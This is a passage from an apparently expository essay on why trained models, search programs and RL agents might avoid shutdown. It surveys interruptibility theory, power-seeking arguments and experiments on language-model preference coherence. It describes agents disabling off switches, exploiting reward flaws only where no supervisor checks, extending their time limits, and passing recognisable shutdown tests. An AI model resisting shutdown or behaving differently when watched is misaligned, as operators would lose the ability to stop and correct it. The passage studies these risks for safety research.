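Ranked by how strongly their actions are selected for expected reward, the trained models are at both ends, with the search programs between them. To tell whether a player leaves the button alone, we would need to know how strongly its actions were selected and whether the score favoured disconnecting the button. Knowing only that it uses a search program, or only that it learned from rewards, would not be enough.

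Tree search follows the same pattern. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty for leaving the network's original probabilities. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one above, so the formula is slightly different. The penalty's weight falls as the number of simulations $N$ grows, roughly as $C/\sqrt{N}$ in the version given by *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026). If $C = 1$ and the search estimates both actions' values accurately, the Shutdown Game player disconnects the button about 3% of the time after 10,000 simulations and 90% after a million.

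The developer also chooses the constant $C$. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that a very large value reproduces the network's original policy, while a value near zero makes the search take the action with the highest estimated value. A developer can therefore make a search program conservative by setting $C$ high, and can also train a model to have almost no restraint.

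### How exact is the match?

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-N returns any given answer. It also shows that the resulting distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ and the reward has a particular form. This reward is the logarithm of the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given answer, apart from a correction for drawing the same answer more than once. In the Shutdown Game, the formula for best-of-N gives $1 - 0.999^N$, as before.

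Because this reward depends only on rank, best-of-N ignores how much better the winner is. Suppose the supervisor stops only one game in a million. Best-of-1,000 with a perfectly accurate scorer would still disconnect the button 63% of the time, because disconnecting ranks first. A model trained on the original reward with $\beta = 0.001$ would almost always leave the button alone, because the advantage of disconnecting it is too small to matter. If the supervisor stopped half of all games, best-of-1,000 would still disconnect the button 63% of the time, but the model would almost always disconnect it.

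Other results cover the original reward, but only under restrictive assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become close as answers get longer, assuming that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed amount of recent text.

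Both proofs require $N$ to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the constraint allows a KL divergence of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer requires about $3 \times 10^{43}$, more than any search program could draw. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base distribution is at most $\log N$, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a tighter bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base distribution, so on long answers it can select more strongly than any practical best-of-N program.

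The proofs also measure closeness per token, which can hide a large difference in a single important decision. Raising the chance of disconnecting the button from 0.1% to 63% takes a KL divergence of only about 3.7, which is less than 0.0004 per token over a 10,000-token answer.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that, for single-token answers that never receive the same reward, the match is exact only if the distribution of rewards has a particular exponential shape. With a finite vocabulary, they found an example in which the mismatch shrinks with the square of the number of possible outputs. Yang and colleagues' simulations suggest that small mismatches are common. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence between the two methods always stayed below 0.01 for $N$ up to 1,000.

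### Moving selection into training, and back out

Sessa and colleagues used their formula to train models, including versions of Google's Gemma, to imitate best-of-N. The trained model produces one answer without a search program, but that answer should come from roughly the same distribution as the program's. If the model copied best-of-1,000 perfectly in the Shutdown Game, it would disconnect the button on its first attempt in 63% of games.

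They also train in rounds, copying best-of-N from the current model and using the result as the next starting point. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 distribution is the same as best-of-4 applied to the original, so the effect compounds. One perfect round of best-of-2 raises the chance of disconnecting to only 0.2%. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024 and raise it to 64%, and after twenty rounds the model almost always disconnects. A KL penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore allow a large overall change if the reference model is also updated between rounds.

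Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, did the reverse and used search to imitate reinforcement learning on models they could not train. Their method runs several copies of an agent in parallel. At certain steps, a separate learned model estimates how much reward each copy will get, and the program drops weak copies and duplicates promising ones. In theory, with enough copies, this samples from the same optimal policy that KL-penalised training aims for.

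On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, a small Qwen model with 25 parallel runs scored higher than the same model after GRPO training. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because Hwang and colleagues report the best run as judged by the task's real reward and took the GRPO scores from another paper. More search did not always raise scores. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored 0.889 with best-of-15 but 0.790 with Hwang and colleagues' method, perhaps because the program dropped runs that would have succeeded. Even if the search and the trained model scored similarly, that would not show that they chose the same actions.

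In their theory, Hwang and colleagues treat chance events in the environment as part of the agent's own policy, so their ideal target gives extra weight to lucky runs as well as good actions. In the Shutdown Game, this would keep the chance of disconnecting at only about 0.101% even at $\beta = 0.001$, as for the conditioned predictor. In practice, however, they train the estimator to predict average future reward, and an accurate estimator of this kind would strongly favour disconnecting at the same low $\beta$.

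### Where training and search come apart

So far, the calculations have assumed that training reaches its optimum. But to learn to disconnect the button, the model first has to try it. In a million training games, the base model would disconnect it about 1,000 times, and only about ten of those games would otherwise have ended in shutdown. With GRPO and groups of eight games, about 92% of groups would contain only wins, and the model would learn nothing from them. In most of the remaining groups, a game with a disconnected button would get the same credit as any other win. The benefit of disconnecting the button is small, and a practical training run might end before the model has learned much from it.

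If the base probability of disconnecting were one in a billion, a million training games would probably never include it. Best-of-N would have the same problem, since it samples from the same model. A program that lists and scores every available action would find disconnecting immediately.

The KL-penalised optimum cannot introduce a new action either. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that it gives positive probability to exactly the same outputs as the base model and limits how much any probability can grow. But in the Shutdown Game the limit is a factor of $e^{0.01/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.001$. The second factor is too large to constrain an action that starts with a probability of one in a thousand.

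The dispute over whether training adds abilities or only sharpens old ones doesn't change this, because on either view the base model in the Shutdown Game can already disconnect the button. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) supports the sharpening view with tests in mathematics, logic, factual questions and code. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that such tests give base models credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. When answers counted only if the reasoning was also correct, training helped regardless of how many attempts the models had.

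A trained policy must also generalise to new cases, whereas a search program scores the options in each new case. Suppose developers train a model in games where the supervisor never presses the button. Disconnecting it has no advantage there, so training to the optimum leaves the probability of disconnecting at 0.1%. If a supervisor in deployment stops half of all games, a model that keeps its trained behaviour will still disconnect the button only 0.1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 with an accurate scorer will do so 63% of the time.

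Habit can also make the trained model worse than the program. A model that learned to disconnect the button in 96% of training games might still disconnect it when the supervisor has promised not to press it. In that case, a program would give both actions the same score and could leave the button alone if the programmer set it to break ties that way. How often interruptions occur during training, and how the learning algorithm records them, can affect which habit the model learns.

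### Does a long chain of thought keep a model near its past behaviour?

Millidge expected amortized systems to stay closer to past behaviour than direct optimizers, and the habitual model did so when it kept leaving the button alone. But a reasoning model behaves more like the search program in that it can read that the supervisor now stops half of all games, work out that disconnecting the button would help, and change its choice without any change to its weights.

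A model could disconnect the button through familiar reasoning, even if it rarely did so in the past. A model trained on coding and games has often listed its options, estimated their chances of success and taken the one most likely to succeed. If it considers the button in 30% of its chains of thought, disconnects it in 90% of those and almost never disconnects it otherwise, it will do so in about 27% of games.

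A KL penalty on the whole text still limits this change, since the text includes the action. But raising the chance of disconnecting from 0.1% to 27% requires a total divergence of at least 1.3. Spread over a 5,000-token chain of thought, 1.3 is less than 0.0003 per token, so developers who judged the model by its average divergence per token could easily overlook the change.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with relying on past behaviour. Its theorem concerns an ideal base model that predicts what trusted people would do. The model considers every possible program that could produce their behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the past, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues maximum reward. If the event and the reward are simple to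 describe, the second program is only slightly longer. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the base model must give the second one some probability.

An agent trained against this base model can exploit that probability. If the second program needs ten extra bits, it starts with about a thousandth of the first program's weight, and the agent can follow the second program after the new event with only a limited increase in KL divergence from the base model. The agent has this opportunity however long it spends pursuing reward and however well the people in the training data behaved. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. This undermines Millidge's hope that fitting safe data better would keep an amortized system safe once reinforcement learning is added.

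Real language models are not ideal predictors of this kind. Cohen and colleagues therefore also trained an agent with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, using the Mixtral language model as its base. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the agent exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of their argument, but it did not test whether an agent would interfere with shutdown.

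A reasoning model may also stop at the first plan that seems good enough, as the depth-first agent did. If it looks for a plan with at least a 95% chance of success and considers normal play first, it will leave the button alone, because normal play succeeds 99% of the time. If the task requires 99.5%, it will reject normal play and keep looking. Disconnecting the button would meet that target. The model might still reject that plan because the supervisor would object, but a program that scored only the game's reward would not take the objection into account.

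## Does training give an agent reasons to avoid being interrupted?

Thornley's theorems take an agent's preferences as given and derive what it will do about a shutdown button. A model's preferences, if it has any, come from training, during which people may stop it many times. If every stop reduces its reward, it may learn to prevent later ones.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls an agent interruptible if interrupting it does not teach it to avoid future interruptions. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Such controls are harder to interfere with, but training may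 still reward an agent for trying.

### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, because the outside job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside average 0.5, so a robot that maximizes the reward it actually receives will stay indoors.

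Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on how it estimates the value of going out. Like RAP, many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, use slightly different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

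Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as replacing the robot's action, here carrying a box, with "shut down". Q-learning's target for going out uses the best action available outside, which is carrying a box, even when the robot was shut down instead. If we ignore discounting, going out keeps its value of 1 and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa's target uses the action that followed, which was shutting down half the time, so the value of going out falls to 0.5 and the robot stays in.

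Whether training gives an agent reasons to avoid being interrupted depends on how developers record the interruption. If they record the rain as part of the environment, so that carrying a box sometimes ends in shutdown, Q-learning also arrives at 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa does the same after a small change to its target, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. They also prove a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealised planner that considers every computable deterministic environment, so indifference to interruption isn't limited to simple agents.

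The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so early in training it must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button. In one schedule used in the proofs, the button works with probability $1 - c/\log t$ at step $t$. With $c = 1$, this probability is about 93% after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small game with an off switch. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, the direct path to the goal earns a reward of 42 but crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent. A detour to a button that disables the off switch earns 38. If a frozen run earns nothing, the direct path averages 21, so the agent does better on average by disabling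 the switch. Sarsa learned to take the detour, while Q-learning learned to take the direct path.

### What four kinds of learner do about overrides

Leike and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in whether an algorithm learns the value of its own behaviour, as Sarsa does, or of the best behaviour, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this is not the dividing line. They study settings where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose, and classify algorithms by the objective that each would satisfy at the end of training:

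| Objective | Example | What it assumes about the next action | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best available action follows | Leaves the switch alone |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The agent's own choice follows | Leaves the switch alone |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed action follows, including any override | Disables the switch |
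| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Nothing: it compares whole policies by the reward they receive | Disables the switch |

Virtual Sarsa learns the value of its own behaviour and still leaves the switch alone, although its individual training runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and move towards those that score well.

An agent can avoid an override by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling a switch or hiding from its supervisor. It can also change its own behaviour so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt tested both in a game where the agent does a task either in simulation or for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first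 checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor kept intervening. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which exploited the flaw in the real environment but not in simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest rewards may be the best ones to have, because their fault is easy to see.

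Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another game, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the damage to their later actions, just as they ignored the off switch. Developers could correct this by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment, if they know in advance which changes the agent should learn about.

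These results are evidence against the view that the danger comes from the maximizing line of code. A Q-learning agent chooses its action by computing $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, as a maximizing wrapper does, yet it leaves the switch alone. The policy from evolution strategies disables the switch, although it samples from learned probabilities and never computes a maximum. The Q-learning agent has no preferential gap. It acts as if pressing the switch could never stop it, so it estimates no gain from disabling the switch. Utility indifference has much the same effect and leaves an agent equally unprepared for the switch to be pressed.

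### Where do the methods behind reasoning models fit?

Developers mostly train reasoning models with GRPO and similar algorithms, which are policy-gradient methods. Neither paper settles how these methods respond to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in one extra experiment and found that it behaved differently from all the other algorithms, but they left a precise account to future work.

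The experiment gave the agent three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and included an override that tended to pick actions the agent's policy made improbable. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action, which led the override to usually pick a better one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54.

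An ordinary shutdown button is a simpler case, and the basic mathematics of policy gradients covers it. If $J$ is the average reward $R$ of a policy $\pi_\phi$ that takes a single action $a$, then

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a)\right].$$

This holds if the update credits the action the policy chose and the chance of an override depends on the situation and the action but not directly on the policy's probabilities. The override in Langlois and Everitt's experiment breaks the second condition. An operator who presses a button in response to the agent's actions satisfies it. In that case, a policy-gradient method behaves like the reward maximizers in the table, because $R$ includes whatever the agent lost through the press.

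If the warehouse robot goes outside with probability $p$, it earns $0.6(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.6 - 0.1p$ on average, so training pushes $p$ down. If the robot can also disable its off switch before going out, and doing so reduces its reward by 0.2, this option earns 0.8. That is more than it earns by staying in, so policy-gradient training pushes it towards disabling the switch. Q-learning would send the robot out with the switch still working, because Q-learning assigns that trip a value of 1.

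Crediting the agent's own choices does not remove this incentive. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) uses PPO, another policy-gradient method, to train a drone to navigate while a supervisor sometimes takes over. Its updates use the probabilities of the actions the policy proposed, even when the supervisor executed different ones. But the rewards come from what the drone did, so if a takeover lowers the reward, training can still make the choices that led to it less likely.

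Developers might instead delete every run that someone interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. The effect depends on the algorithm. In the Shutdown Game, a stopped game scores 0, which adds nothing to the update in the basic policy-gradient formula. Deleting the game therefore changes nothing, and the player still learns to disconnect the button. With GRPO, if developers delete the stopped games before comparing games within each group, all the remaining games score 1 and the player learns nothing about the button.

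*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent can still have an incentive to avoid the button press even if learning is turned off when someone presses it. If the press also ends the trial, the agent collects less reward in that trial. When operators mostly stop runs that are going badly, deleting those runs from the training data also removes the failures that the agent most needs to learn from.

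### A counting argument about new situations

If nobody interrupts a model during training, the training doesn't directly shape how it responds to interruption. Its behaviour when it first encounters a shutdown button then depends on how it generalises. Some researchers try to predict this behaviour by counting the goals that the model could have learned.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They prove that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down or destroy it, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Their theorems concern optimal policies, and they left learned policies to future work.

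In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) explain the counting argument with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, or with Pac-Man eating a cherry or an apple, and these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in only two of the six possible orders, so Pac-Man should stay alive in the other four.

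Turner and Tadepalli's result requires only a "retargetable" decision procedure, which need not maximize anything. Retargetable roughly means that changing the procedure's settings can switch its choice from death to survival. Their examples include a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1, so five of the six settings keep Pac-Man alive even though the rule has no utilities. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

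Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the argument to an agent that has learned a goal. They model the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. Their setting has four parts:

1. During training, the agent visits some states and learns to act optimally in them.
2. Many reward functions would have made the same behaviour optimal. These form the "training-compatible goal set".
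3. The agent learns one goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely.
4. The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It cannot get back to any state that it visited in training.

The video game CoinRun shows how an agent's training can be consistent with more than one goal. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both explained the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

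Training gives no information about the rewards of states that the agent never visited. We can therefore swap the rewards of two such states, and the new goal will fit the training just as well. Suppose shutting down gives a single reward of 10, and another unvisited state gives 0.5 for every step the agent spends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in that state forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 0.5 and staying is worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$, so the agent stays there instead.

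The swap works because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. If there are $n$ states that it can keep returning to often enough, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different partners that favour carrying on. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, and their result depends on this. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of −1, while staying on gives −2 per step for ten steps, or −20 in total. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down gives −2 and staying on gives −10 in total, so the agent still shuts down. An agent that learned to treat extra steps as negative might therefore have less reason to resist shutdown.

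They list their other simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli similarly caution that policy gradients use reward to adjust a network's weights, which does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward, or anything else, in new situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power. According to the paper, such results should predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most coding agents are not in that position.

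### How much does training leave open?

Thorstad uses his albino snake example to reject the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely. A person who finds the snake unattended could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, he argues, an artificial agent would walk away at most half the time, and less often with each extra option. But trained models learn to recognise features such as theft and use them to judge new cases. A model that has seen similar requests may likewise work out that it should honour a new shutdown request.

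We can allow for this by changing the odds. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown $w$ times as likely as each of its $n$ partners. The chance that the agent shuts down is then

$$\frac{w}{w+n}.$$

With nine partners, the chance is 10% at equal odds and reaches 90% only when $w$ is 81. Thorstad is right that $w$ is unlikely to be 1, since language models generalise too well for training to have no bearing on new cases. But the counting argument shows how strongly training must favour shutdown to outweigh the other goals, and nobody has measured $w$ for shutdown.

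Thorstad also accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. A model would then have to generalise from similar cases, and its behaviour would depend on which cases it treats as similar. The CoinRun agent generalised from the wrong feature of its training. A coding agent might treat a notice that its process will stop in one minute like a user's instruction, which it was trained to follow, or like a crashed server or missing file, which it was trained to work around.

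Ordinary training may also directly teach an agent to avoid interruption. Thorstad notes that standard reinforcement learning agents often learn to press a button that extends a small grid game, because they can then collect more coins. He sees nothing wrong with this when a longer run does more good. Many training tasks for language models have time or usage limits, and an unfinished attempt usually scores 0. If the model finds a way to extend its limit, training will reward it for doing so, even though nobody meant to teach it anything about shutdown.

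### The planner's reasons and the model's

A hand-built planner avoids interruption whenever it predicts, using its world model, that interfering will lead to a higher score. It can do this on its first run, before it has ever lost anything to an interruption. If an operator edits how outcomes are scored, the planner's choice can change at the next decision.

A trained model avoids interruption if doing so earned reward in training, or if a goal or habit it learned in other situations generalises to avoiding interruption. Changing the reward after training doesn't affect the model's behaviour until developers train it again. Two models with identical training scores can respond differently the first time they encounter a shutdown button, since training may never have tested that situation.

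Reasoning models can learn from lost reward to avoid interruptions, and they can also work out reasons to avoid them. The agents in Orseau and Armstrong's robot example learn about interruptions only from their own experience, so a suitable learning rule can keep them from learning that interruptions reduce reward. A language model has learned about off switches from its pre-training data and can reason about a shutdown notice in its chain of thought, so it might try to avoid shutdown even if no interruption ever reduced its reward.

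### What shutdowns in the training data would change

Developers could include shutdowns in training on purpose, but they would have to choose a score for the runs that someone stops. Take a coding agent that passes its tests in 60% of uninterrupted runs. An operator stops 20% of runs at random, unless the agent has disabled the stop command:

| Score for a stopped run | Average if it leaves the command alone | Average if it disables the command | What training favours |
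|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Disabling the command |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | Leaving it alone, or getting the operator to stop the run |

In the middle row, a stopped agent receives the reward it could have expected without the stop. Orseau and Armstrong trace these "compensatory rewards" to Armstrong's earlier work. The method requires a good estimate for each task. If the agent passes 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, a flat score of 0.6 for stopped tasks rewards it for avoiding stops on easy tasks and seeking them on hard ones. The bottom row has the same fault that Soares and colleagues found in a high fixed payoff for shutting down.

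Shutdown examples would also weaken the counting argument. Once training has visited a state, swapping its reward could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, so fewer swaps would be possible. By Krakovna and Kramar's reasoning, this would help only in the states the examples cover. If Thorstad is right about generalisation, a varied set of examples would help much more widely, especially if it included stops halfway through valuable work and stops without a stated reason.

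The examples would have to reward how the agent behaves before it is switched off, as well as ending up switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines shutdown roughly as ending up switched off, and acknowledges that an agent could meet the definition even if it resisted for a time or influenced the decision to shut it down. Developers would therefore need to check what the agent did before it stopped, as well as whether it stopped.

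Developers would also need shutdown tests that they never use in training. In Langlois and Everitt's oversight game, evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation because the supervisor was checking there. A model trained on recognisable shutdown tests could similarly learn to comply only in situations that look like those tests, and it would pass all of them.

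## Do reasoning models behave as the theorems predict when told they will be shut down?

The shutdown theorems describe agents whose choices fit a stable ranking, so we should check whether reasoning models' choices fit one before looking at how the models respond to a shutdown.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two events and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B. The researchers also asked each question with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for the average utility $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each event that best explained the answers, using the formula

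$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns the difference in utility into a probability.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. These results are evidence for Transitivity and, more roughly, for Better Chances.

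The evidence that models act on these rankings is weaker. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. Thornley assumes an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one, but these models often did.

They also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after up to five years. GPT-4o's answers gave considerable weight to distant rewards. The Third Theorem requires only some patience of this kind, but a stated preference about money doesn't show that a model would give up progress on a task to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed.

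None of these results shows whether a model has preferential gaps. A model that must answer A or B will pick one even if it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently models chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But if a model picks A half the time, we have to improve A slightly and ask again to tell whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

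Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test of this type. They took 100 of the same event descriptions and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each. A series about a medical treatment, for example, might run from slight relief to a complete cure. Each version then competed against 30 unrelated events, with 20 trials per pair. If a model's values are coherent, its chance of choosing the treatment should never fall as the treatment improves. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed:

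| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But even in the best result, about a quarter of the comparisons contained at least one reversal.

The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. A preferential gap can also look like incoherence on this test. If a model had a gap between the treatment and an unrelated event, and chose between them by a fair coin toss each time, there would be a less than 1% chance that its seven measured rates never dipped. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether a model is incoherent or has preferences that Completeness rules out.

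### One noisy ranking or several?

A model could also rank options consistently within each answer but use different rankings on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in a driverless-car dilemma, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set.

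If a single ranking plus random noise explains a model's choices, then a model that picks A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time, should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 70% would break this rule without creating a cycle, so a model can pass Mazeika and colleagues' test for cycles and still fail this one. All seven models broke the rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. Some also produced cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

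Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking. For the driverless-car dilemmas, they estimated the effective number of rankings at 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B, 4.9 for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 2.6 for human respondents. When they checked the method on artificial data, it became less reliable at five rankings. Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values, since OLMo 3 7B had an estimate of 4.9 for city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

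For shutdown, it matters whether the mixture of rankings is real. Suppose a model ranks finishing its task first in 70% of runs and obeying the operator first in the other 30%. Across all runs, the model does not reliably choose Prevent, so it is not shutdown-averse by Thornley's definition. But an operator who presses the button is dealing with a single run, and in that run the model may behave exactly like an agent the First Theorem describes.

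Option Set Independence, the condition that a preference doesn't depend on what else is on offer, fails more clearly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments with almost perfect consistency and avoided any that was plainly worse than another. But adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model favoured an investment, as could moving that investment to a different place in the list.

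These changes affected the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they altered the choice mainly when a model was close to indifferent. By analogy, a model that strongly prefers to finish its task might choose Prevent regardless of the order in which its options are listed, while the order might decide a close case. However, the models in this experiment answered with a single token, so the results don't show what they would choose after a long chain of thought.

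Models that choose consistently between investments may not do so when the choices concern the models themselves. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six AI-specific trade-offs between scoring points and a competing consideration of varying intensity. The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, and the model had a switching point within the tested range in only 15 of those 23. A planner that added up fixed scores would have a switching point, though it could lie outside that range.

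### Does longer reasoning make a model more consistent?

Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more coherent, but a long chain of thought can also be a sign of unstable behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether reasoning models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. They then divided the error into two parts:

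$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error due to variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and the number of actions. Harder questions explain part of this, since models reason longer about them. But Hägele and colleagues found that, among answers to the same question, the longer half still had higher error-incoherence, though both halves were about equally accurate.

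Setting a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the GPT-5.4 results. Allowing a model to reason may help it check its answer, while an unusually long chain of reasoning on a particular attempt may mean it has failed to settle on an answer.

In one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a single answer about shutdown can be almost no evidence of a stable preference.

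They conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an exception for badly specified training rewards, because a model that gets better at earning the wrong reward will fail more consistently. If training scores every unfinished task 0, including interrupted ones, a tendency to avoid interruption could be a consistent error of that kind.

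### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle
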